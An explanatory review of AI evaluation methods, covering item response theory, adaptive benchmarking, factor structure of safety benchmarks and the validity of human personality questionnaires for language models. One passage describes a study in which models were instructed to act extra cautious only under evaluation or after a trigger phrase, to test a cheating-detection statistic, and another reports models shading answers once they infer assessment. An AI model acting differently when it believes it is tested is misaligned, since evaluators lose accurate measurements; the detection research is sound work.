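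The study covers only hate speech and offensive language, and the effects may be smaller for labels with clear right answers. It doesn't include Claude or Gemini, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't vary the wording of the definitions, so the real uncertainty could be larger. Much of the evidence on annotation sensitivity, in people and in models, comes from one group of researchers and the same 3,000 tweets.

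Reiter and colleagues advise anyone who uses a model to estimate a rate to try at least two reasonable designs on the same items, and to report the range if the exact figure matters. Comparisons are safer. If an evaluator uses the same setup to measure how often two chatbots are offensive, and the setup adds five points to both rates, the difference between them is still correct. But if one chatbot writes much longer replies, and the labelling model judges long replies more harshly when it sees six at a time, the setup will favour the chatbot with shorter replies.

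## How does psychometrics change the scoring of models?

Most evaluators score a model by the percentage of items it gets right, which treats every item as equally useful. But an item that every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them, and an item with a mistake in its answer key can favour the weaker model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found large differences between items in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions on subjects from law to abstract algebra. Many questions were no longer difficult for models released after June 2024. One question separated strong models from weak ones very well, but some models that had done well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on two others.

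Psychometricians have long had the same problem with exams for people, and they use item response theory to account for such differences between items when scoring.

### One sharp question or sixteen blunt ones

The version that NLP researchers use most is the two-parameter model:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **P** is the probability that a model answers the item correctly.
- **θ** (theta) is the model's ability. Nobody can observe it directly, and analysts usually set the scale so that the average test-taker has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
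- **b** is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around that point.
- **exp** is the exponential function.

The analyst starts with a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. A program then estimates the model abilities and the item difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table.

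Suppose two items have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. A model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering either correctly. On the first item, a model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance and a model with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance. On the second, their chances are 62% and 38%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence about which model is better.

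Statisticians measure this evidence as information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

For the model of ability 0, the sharp item has 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 unit of information, and the blunt one has 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. One sharp item gives as much information as sixteen blunt ones. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so sixteen sharp items give a standard error of 0.25 and sixteen blunt ones give 1.

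This advantage disappears when a model's ability is far from the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 3 will answer the sharp item correctly 99.8% of the time, so the item's information falls to about 0.010. The blunt item still provides 0.037, nearly four times as much.

Two models can also have the same percentage but different abilities. If each answers one of the two items correctly, both score 50%, but the best estimate of ability is 0.86 for the model that got the sharp item right and −0.86 for the other. Two items are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the standard error here is about 1.3.

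In the two-parameter model, a correct answer to a hard question earns no extra credit when every language model takes the same items, because only the items' discriminations affect their weights. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, so ranking language models by ability produces the same order as ranking them by percentage correct. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* that the two measures had a correlation of 0.99 on a set of online comments and put the language models in the same order.

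Even the Rasch model helps when language models take different items, since 70% on hard questions may indicate more ability than 80% on easy ones. The two-parameter model can also change the ranking of language models that take the same test, if the items differ in discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks.

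Psychometrics can also help find mistakes in answer keys. If strong models tend to miss an item that weak ones get right, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used the answers of 114 models to look for such items in seven benchmarks, and about 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones were mislabelled. Someone still has to read the flagged items, because an unusual item may just be ambiguous.

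### How the method came into NLP

John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu introduced item response theory to NLP in 2016. Wu was a quantitative psychologist at Boston College, so the first paper was a collaboration between the two fields. They had many people judge whether one sentence followed from another, used the answers to estimate the properties of each item, and placed an NLP system on the same scale as the people. A high percentage of correct answers didn't always mean a high ability estimate, because the estimate also depended on which items the system got right.

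Collecting so many human answers for every benchmark would be expensive, so in 2019 Lalor, Wu and Yu used answers from many models instead. This made the method affordable, but it also meant that difficulty measured how hard a question was for models rather than for people.

Researchers in other parts of AI were trying similar things. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) treated video games as the items and game-playing programs as the test-takers.

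In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues, including Lalor, proposed leaderboards that would estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination along with each system's ability. They were mainly NLP researchers, with no psychometrician among them as far as their affiliations show. Borrowing the method was perhaps easier by then, since Lalor had already worked with someone who knew it well.

Psychometrics soon became attractive mainly because it could save computing time and money. Running one model on the whole of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, could take more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors or cost over $10,000, according to *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (2023). *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), by Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, showed that 100 carefully chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score on all 14,000 in MMLU. The team came from a statistics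 department, a department of translation and language sciences, IBM and MIT. One of the statisticians, Gongjun Xu, also does research in psychometrics.

### Choosing the next question

A fixed set of 100 items can't suit every model. Easy items say little about a strong model and hard ones say little about a weak one. Computerized adaptive tests for people, such as the GMAT for business schools, deal with this by choosing each question according to the previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did the same for language models. Most of them worked in NLP at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) or the University of Washington, but they included Chun Wang, a psychometrician who specialises in adaptive testing. Their method has four steps:

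1. Estimate every item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of models that have already taken the whole benchmark. The team used 102 models.
2. Give the new model a first item and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Give it the item with the most information at that ability, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the number of items reaches a limit or the standard error is small enough.

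They tried this on six models, testing each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that supposedly measures the same ability. The table shows the average error in the predicted rank, so lower is better.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
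|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten items, switching from percentages to abilities improved the prediction more than choosing items adaptively did. With 500 items, neither made much difference. Adaptive choice did more to keep scores steady, which helps developers who test a model repeatedly during training tell real progress from random jumps. With 100 items, the measure of these jumps was 19.8 for percentages, 17.8 for abilities from random items and 6.1 for abilities from adaptively chosen items. Adaptive sets of 100 MMLU items also contained fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 in random sets.

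Predicting one benchmark from another is convergent evidence at best, and two benchmarks can agree because they have the same weakness. The models were also fairly small and still in training. Comparing the best finished models is harder because the method gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the original 102 models could answer. A much stronger model would soon reach these items, and the test could no longer choose sensibly among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly.

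Choosing the items that best separate strong models from weak ones (those with high discrimination) can also change what a test covers. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the MMLU subjects with the highest average discrimination included high school government and psychology, and those with the lowest were college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics. Keeping only the most discriminating items could therefore produce an efficient test of general knowledge with hardly any maths. Developers of tests for people usually prevent this by fixing how many questions must come from each subject.

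Fonseca Rivera's team, made up of two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, applied adaptive testing to safety evaluation. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the cost by 97% to 99%. The team also used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is and is used in psychometrics to detect cheating. For example, a pupil who fails the easy questions but passes the hard ones may have cheated, even if the total score looks normal.

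To test the statistic, the team told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. In some runs, this instruction applied only to one kind of harmful request or only after a certain phrase. The statistic flagged at least 80% of these selective cases, with a threshold that also flags 10% of normal models. If the behaviour were rare, many of the flags would be false alarms. For example, if ten of 1,000 models were cheating, it would flag eight of them and 99 normal ones. The statistic is also unsuited to detecting a model that becomes more cautious on every item, because such a model just looks safer. To detect that, the team had to compare the model's ability with an earlier estimate.

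### Giving a factor a name

All of this assumes that the items measure one ability. Factor analysis is a way to check. It starts with the correlations between tests and looks for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for them.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for their eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on two of the benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If a company averaged all eight benchmarks into one safety score, a model that refused more could gain on one benchmark and lose on another.

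The names given to the factors are less certain than the numbers. The factor called contextual harm comes mainly from two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. AdvBench consists of ordinary harmful requests, so it's not obvious why it belongs under contextual harm. But these are the only two of the eight benchmarks in which a program scores replies by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect how the replies were scored. Psychologists know this problem well, because the results of two questionnaires can agree just because both use the same method.

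Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, looks for several abilities at the level of single items. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the usual formula is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d sets how hard the item is overall. If a₁ is large and a₂ is near zero, the item mostly measures the first ability. If both are large, a model that is weak in one can make up for it with the other.

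The team fitted the model to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. They didn't specify what each benchmark was for. Two dimensions emerged, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis. Most benchmarks measured what their makers intended, but there were some exceptions:

- **BBQ** is a test of social stereotypes that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark. It was much more closely related to reasoning. One item is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can fail it because it loses track of who is who.
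- **WMDP** tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and a model scores well if it doesn't provide this knowledge. Better reasoners got lower scores. A weak model can therefore look safe because it knows too little to be dangerous.
- **WildJailbreak** contains harmful requests, which were related to safety, and harmless ones, which were more closely related to reasoning.
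- **HarmBench** has requests for things like phishing emails, which were related to safety, and requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which were much less so.

This helps anyone who has to interpret a low BBQ score. But the team included six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that they found two dimensions that fit those descriptions. Repeating the analysis on the same data shows that the result isn't an accident of the computation, but not that the same dimensions would appear with different benchmarks.

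*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audited only HarmBench and found that one dimension couldn't account for the responses. A statistical model with seven dimensions, one for each subject, predicted unseen responses about as well as one with three dimensions, for standard, contextual and copyright requests. Their prediction errors were 0.255 and 0.258, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. These results indicate that HarmBench measures more than one thing, but they don't establish what those things are.

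Factors can also stand for something other than an ability. If a school gave the same tests to children aged six to sixteen, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and a factor analysis would find one large factor that was mostly age. Kearns (2025), in his Oxford Internet Institute master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that something similar happens with language models, where the largest factor is mostly size. Kearns, who had also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, posted the thesis in February 2026.

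Kearns compares two groups of researchers who had been working on the same question separately. Social scientists, including the psychologist Ryan Burnell, had applied the factor models that psychologists use for human intelligence. These models allow for measurement error but don't include a language model's size. Computer scientists had adapted scaling laws, which predict performance from size without allowing for measurement error. In Kearns's combined model, size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than the factor models after adjusting for complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than the scaling laws did.

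That is good evidence that the statistical model should include size. It doesn't establish that the remaining factors are real abilities, because a useful summary of past scores can predict new ones without corresponding to anything inside the language models. To establish that, researchers would also need to show that a factor predicts success outside the benchmarks, or that training a language model in one skill changes the matching factor but not the others.

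### A small and closely related class

Item response theory was designed for exams with thousands of candidates and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas benchmarks usually have thousands of questions and a hundred or so models. The standard software also tends to assume that ability is normally distributed, but there is no reason to expect this of the models that happen to be on a leaderboard.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods. The team included Susu Zhang, a psychometrician, and Ziang Xiao, who helped to organise the HEAL workshops. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks, so they knew the true values that the methods were meant to estimate. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but their estimates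 of items and rankings could be unreliable if there were few models or if abilities weren't normally distributed.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the effects of a small sample in real data. They split their models into two halves, found the 25 items that best distinguished between models in one half, and measured the discrimination of those items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, because many had looked good by luck. When the team added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

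*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* provides more reassuring evidence. Its estimates for 1,000 items from a harder version of MMLU stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out each developer's models in turn, from a pool of 122. This is compatible with the earlier result, because estimates can be stable for most items and still be poor for the most extreme ones, which an adaptive test tends to select.

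Many models in a pool are also related, because they are versions of the same few systems or were trained on much the same text. If 100 models fell into ten groups of near-identical models, the effective sample size would be about ten, and the usual standard errors would be far too small.

Models make similar mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. On puzzles that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. The two-parameter model can account for an item that every model fails by giving it a high difficulty. But it can't represent one family of models missing an item that other models of the same ability get right, since it gives the more able model a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an alternative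 that also places models and items on a map, where a model does better on the items near it.

Training data can cause a similar problem. If every model has seen an item during training, the item will seem easy. If only newer models have seen it, and they are also better in general, the item will seem to separate strong models from weak ones very well, although it partly measures which models have memorised the answer. An adaptive test could then choose it often. Developers can also train more easily for a test that relies on few items, which is why examiners who test people limit how often they use each question.

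The wording of a test item may affect its discrimination more than the content does. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same maths problems in several languages. The average correlation between an item's discrimination in one language and in another was only 0.103. The paper attributes this to features of the wording in each language, but noisy estimates would also produce low correlations, so some of the difference may not be real.

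### Right sixteen times in a row

An efficient test almost never gives an easy item to a strong model. An item with a discrimination of 1 gives about 100 times as much information about a model with an ability of 3 when the item's difficulty is 3 as when it is −3. But people who use a model also care whether it makes silly mistakes, and an adaptive test isn't designed to look for them.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), a Google team that included Burnell, present a benchmark of 544 items that are easy for most people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The items come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that require the same skill but change details like names, layout or the order of clauses, which sometimes changes the answer.

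Each of 18 models answered every item six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the probability that four of the six answers, drawn at random, would all be correct. One wrong answer in six lowers this probability from 1 to 5/15, or one in three. Multiplying the probabilities for the four items in a family gives the family score, which is the chance that all sixteen drawn answers are correct. Here are six of the 18 models.

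| Model | One try | Four tries at one item | Four tries at all four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 6.6 points apart on one try and 29.4 points apart when they have to succeed on all sixteen. The gap widens partly because small error rates compound over repeated tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would give 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, on all sixteen. It scored 92.4% because it mostly failed the same few items every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from items that a model always got wrong and half from items that it sometimes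 got right.

Kelly and colleagues call this reliability, but they mean how consistently the model succeeds, not how consistent the test is. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero despite being perfectly consistent.

A model that failed one variant in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, but different models often failed the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants had only 11 failures combined. So the variants were less interchangeable than they looked, and an evaluator who tested only one of those three would have seen almost no problem.

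The results also show why a single ability is not enough to describe a model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a higher family score than GPT-6.1 Terra on maths and algorithms (93.3% against 86.6%) but a much lower one on vision (47.9% against 71.4%). Errors in visual perception accounted for about 73% of all wrong answers. Some failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and its family score would have been 67.4% if those refusals had counted as correct.

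These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an item only if at least one model in their trial panel had failed it, although 16 of the 18 models they later tested came out after they had finished collecting the items. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Four people tried each original item, and the team kept only those that at least three of them solved. On these items, people were right 90.8% of the time, less than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on a single try. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat an item, so it's unknown how many would be right sixteen times in a row.

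People and models did worst on different kinds of items. Across the 315 original items the team considered, people scored lowest on maths and algorithms (76%) and highest on vision (84%). The model scores, which cover only the items that made it into the benchmark, were highest on maths and algorithms (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. In 2016, Lalor, Wu and Yu estimated item difficulty from human answers. If someone did the same with these items, many of those rated easiest would be among the hardest for the models.

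## Can tests made for people be given to language models?

People and models had trouble with different kinds of items in Humanity's First Exam, so an item's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for models. This makes it harder to evaluate models with tests that psychologists have already written for people.

Tests made for people appeal to evaluators because most of the development work is already done. A good personality questionnaire comes with a scoring key, typical human scores, research on what the scores predict, and items that psychologists have tried out on large samples. An evaluator can give it to a chatbot in a few minutes. Researchers had GPT-3 fill in questionnaires on psychopathy and narcissism, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared the model's exam results with those of human candidates. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025),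 early models often scored high on such "dark" traits, while newer ones consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

But psychologists validated these tests on people, and the same questions may measure something else in a model. Wallach and colleagues also warn against transferring tests from people to models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

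### When the same score means the same thing

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same score means the same thing in both. More exactly, test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this when they translate a questionnaire or compare men with women. They usually start from a simple model of how someone answers an item:

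X = α + λξ + ε

- **X** is the answer, say from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).
- **ξ** (xi) is the test-taker's level of the trait, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **λ** (lambda) is the loading, or how much the answer rises with the trait.
- **α** is the intercept, the typical answer of someone with an average level of the trait.
- **ε** is everything else that affects the answer.

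Suppose that for people the item "I am talkative" has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. A person one standard deviation above average in extraversion will typically answer 3.8. If models tend to agree with any statement, their intercept might be 3.8, and a model with average extraversion would give the same answer as the extraverted person. If the loading for models were 0.1, even large differences in extraversion would hardly change the answer.

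To check for invariance, researchers use confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of items fits the answers:

1. They fit the same structure to each group separately, for example five traits with twelve items each. If it fits badly in either group, they stop.
2. They require the loadings to be equal in both groups. If the fit hardly gets worse, they can compare how the trait relates to other things.
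3. They also require equal intercepts. Only then can they compare average scores and say that one group is more extraverted.
4. For the strictest form, they require the leftover variation to be equal as well.

### Agreeing with opposites

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave personality tests made for people to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Three of the four researchers worked at a Max Planck institute for AI research, and the fourth, Augustin Kelava, is a psychometrician at the University of Tübingen.

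They began with a 50-item questionnaire that more than a million people had filled in online. It measures the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) and includes items for both ends of each trait. If a respondent answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", the scoring key reverses the second answer to 6 − 4, or 2. The team calls the gap between the two scores, here 4 − 2 = 2, agree bias. It averaged close to zero in people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's value was high but not extreme, since about 11% of people had a higher one.

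The same respondent's extraversion score is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3, the middle of the scale. In one reference sample, the human averages for the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. A program that agreed with everything would therefore look like a fairly well-balanced person, so Sühr and colleagues argue in their later paper that a human-like average is almost no evidence of a human-like personality.

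For the second experiment in 2023, the models answered a 60-item questionnaire, the BFI-2, while imitating 100 invented people. Human answers fall into five clear groups of items, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. The team then tried a structure with three subscales per trait. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, this structure scored 0.90 for people, 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.39 for GPT-3.5. Because of these low scores, the team stopped the check at its first step.

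Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether a questionnaire's items give consistent results, was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.87 for people. Judged on reliability alone, the test would seem to work better on Llama 2.

One hundred questionnaires is a small sample for this analysis, and all three models are now old. The 2025 paper adds the example of one item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", whose loading on openness was 0.60 in 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that openness accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

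In that comparison, Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of one model as 100 people, a weakness they partly acknowledge. If a psychologist gave one person the same questionnaire 100 times, the answers would vary with mood and attention, and nobody would expect the five traits to emerge from them. The result is a good reason not to interpret variation between runs as personality, but it is weaker evidence about differences between models. To study those differences, researchers would need a large sample of models, but most of the thousands available descend from a few families.

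### 1,250 imaginary people

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for using human questionnaires. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind and from Cambridge's psychology department and Psychometrics Centre, and the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*. The psychologists' contribution shows in the design, which includes many of the checks a test developer would expect.

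The team tested 18 models. They combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five versions of the instructions and five of the rating scale, which gave 1,250 imaginary respondents per model. Each respondent answered two personality questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented every item separately, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

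The researchers then tested whether scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires were correlated, and whether they were more strongly correlated than scores for different traits. They wanted the difference between the two correlations to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, not trained to follow instructions | 0.05 | −0.24 |
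| Flan-PaLM 62B, trained to follow instructions | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Larger models trained to follow instructions did best. Their scores also correlated with scores on the other tests much as human scores do. For example, imaginary people who scored high on agreeableness tended to score low on aggression.

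In a further experiment, the team asked models to be, for example, "extremely talkative" or "a bit silent", using 104 adjectives and nine levels per trait. Scores closely followed the requested level in 11 of 12 models, and the instructions also affected the social media posts the models wrote.

Serapio-García and colleagues mostly checked different things from Sühr and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Total scores on two questionnaires can agree well even if the individual items don't form five distinct groups, and Serapio-García and colleagues examined this grouping only in an exploratory analysis. Their main questionnaire was also five times as long as the BFI-2, and longer questionnaires tend to give more reliable scores.

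The high correlations are evidence that a model can play a character consistently. A model trained on enough text will rate "talkative" and "the life of the party" alike because it has learned that they describe the same sort of person. The posts don't show more than this, because the instruction to be talkative changes both the questionnaire answers and the posts, and a developer could predict the posts from the instruction alone. A harder test would be whether scores predict how models behave when they haven't been told to adopt a personality.

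For some purposes, it is enough for a model to play a character consistently. A company could reasonably use the questionnaire to check whether its customer service chatbot keeps to the cheerful character in its instructions, without claiming that the chatbot has a cheerful personality.

### Would you buy from Amazon again?

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire from research on why people accept new technology. The researchers asked 248 people and four older models whether Amazon's product recommendations were useful and easy to use, and whether they would keep buying from Amazon. Each model filled in the 13 items 500 times. To get varied answers, the researchers picked the first question and its answer at random and let the model continue.

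Three of the four models, all but Llama 2, met the usual standards for whether the items for each quality belonged together. The researchers then estimated how strongly each opinion predicted the intention to buy.

| Respondents | Effect of usefulness | Effect of ease of use | Variation in intention explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3% |
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7% |
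| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3% |
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9% |

Li and colleagues found that ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness to people, while usefulness mattered more in every model. They still conclude that the human findings generalise to the models, because all the effects are positive and statistically significant. But a retailer who surveyed GPT-4o instead of customers would probably work on usefulness when customers care more about ease of use. The researchers also report no test of invariance, and it's hard to say what it could mean for a model that has never bought anything to agree with "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon".

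### Questions left blank

A more cautious approach is to treat the answers as a pattern of behaviour and make no claim about personality. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The researchers gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, with 157 items in total. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese. The researchers work in engineering, AI and physics, and none lists a psychology department, so they were using tests from outside their own fields.

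Shao and colleagues found that the patterns were stable enough to identify a model. A classifier that had seen four runs per language could tell which of the nine models had produced the fifth run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was correct up to 78% of the time. This is good evidence that models differ consistently. However, a pattern can identify a model without measuring anything about its character, just as a fingerprint can identify a person. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the patterns predict what models do in other tasks.

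After up to five attempts, the models gave no usable answer to 13.32% of items. The share was 1.94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Missing answers were more common in English (17.16%) than in Chinese (9.48%). On one questionnaire, the models gave no usable answer to 35.56% of the extraversion items, but they nearly always answered items about dominating or hurting others.

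Discarding the blanks loses this information and may also distort the scores. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining answers for each trait, so two models' extraversion scores can come from different items. Item response theory can fairly compare models that answered different items, but only if the items work the same way for both models.

### What else can produce a score?

A model's answer may depend on the position of the options, regardless of their content. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) note in *Probable but Not Valid* that models' survey answers vary strongly with the order and labels of the options, and correcting for this moves the answers towards an even spread. Suppose a model picks option A 60% of the time, regardless of its meaning. If A means "strongly disagree", the model will look introverted on a list of extraverted statements, and if the researcher reverses the options,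 it will look extraverted. Averaging the results from both orders removes much of the effect. If the model then chooses every option about equally often, it had no consistent opinion to measure.

Contamination is a problem for questionnaires as well as benchmarks, because models have probably seen the well-known ones during training, often with the scoring key and an explanation of what each answer means. Although a personality questionnaire has no right answers to memorise, some answers are more flattering than others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers became more socially desirable as they answered more items, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. A shift that large would move a person from an average score to one higher than about 88% of the population's.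 The effect was stronger in more capable models, and it seemed to occur because the models could infer that they were being assessed.

Wording affects models as it does human annotators, but not always in the same way. The same 2026 paper reports differences of 5% to 20% between translations of an item. Shao and colleagues found that rewording their instructions without changing the meaning considerably changed some models' answers and blanks but hardly affected GPT-5.4. They gave the second version two months after the first, so updates to the models may account for part of the change.

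For an evaluator, the most serious problem with self-reports is that they may not predict behaviour. The title of the 25-model paper refers to such a gap. Sühr and colleagues also cite research by Jung and colleagues on tests of sexism, racism and morality, which found that models' rankings on the tests didn't carry over to their behaviour in related tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model gives sexist career advice should therefore ask it for career advice rather than rely on a sexism test. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) draws a broader conclusion in its title.

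### Standing in for 100 Lithuanian employees

Some researchers have models fill in questionnaires in place of people, because surveying people is slow and expensive. Invariance matters even more here, since the models' answers are useful only if they support the same conclusions as people's answers would.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position, and asked it to answer as each employee would. They tested 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the rating scale instead of text.

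Their overall score, with a maximum of 1, combines five comparisons with the human data:

Score = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G

D compares how often respondents chose each answer, C compares the correlations between items, and R compares the reliability of one questionnaire. M compares how much attitudes affect performance through engagement, and G compares the differences between groups such as managers and other staff.

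| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.886 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| MiniMax M3, the best language model | 0.813 |
| Median of the 47 ordinary language models | 0.695 |
| Jev 1.13, the best decision model | 0.681 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, the lowest of the 47 | 0.510 |

The statistical model reproduces only the distribution of answers to each item and the correlations between items, and the best language model did no better. But the statistical model needs real answers from similar people, which a researcher may not have.

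The overall score doesn't show whether the best language models do worse than real respondents. MiniMax M3 got a perfect 1.00 on M, while the real answers of the 100 employees got 0.71, because M is very noisy in a sample of this size. When the researchers compared everything with those 100 employees alone, other samples of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 and the best language model reached 0.84.

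The average correlation between items was 0.22 in people and 0.36 in the typical ordinary model, so the imaginary employees were too consistent. In GPT-5.4-mini's answers, the correlation between attitudes and performance was 0.748, twice the 0.372 found in people. In seven cases, real people showed no significant indirect effect of one quality on another through a third, but GPT-5.4-mini's answers showed a significant effect in six of the seven. A psychologist who relied on these answers could easily publish an effect that doesn't exist.

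Models also couldn't predict what a particular person would answer. Every decision model's forecasts were worse than using the answer frequencies of other employees, by 6% to 55%. A regression that used the profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, which means that much of the problem is that age and job title are weak predictors of how someone feels at work.

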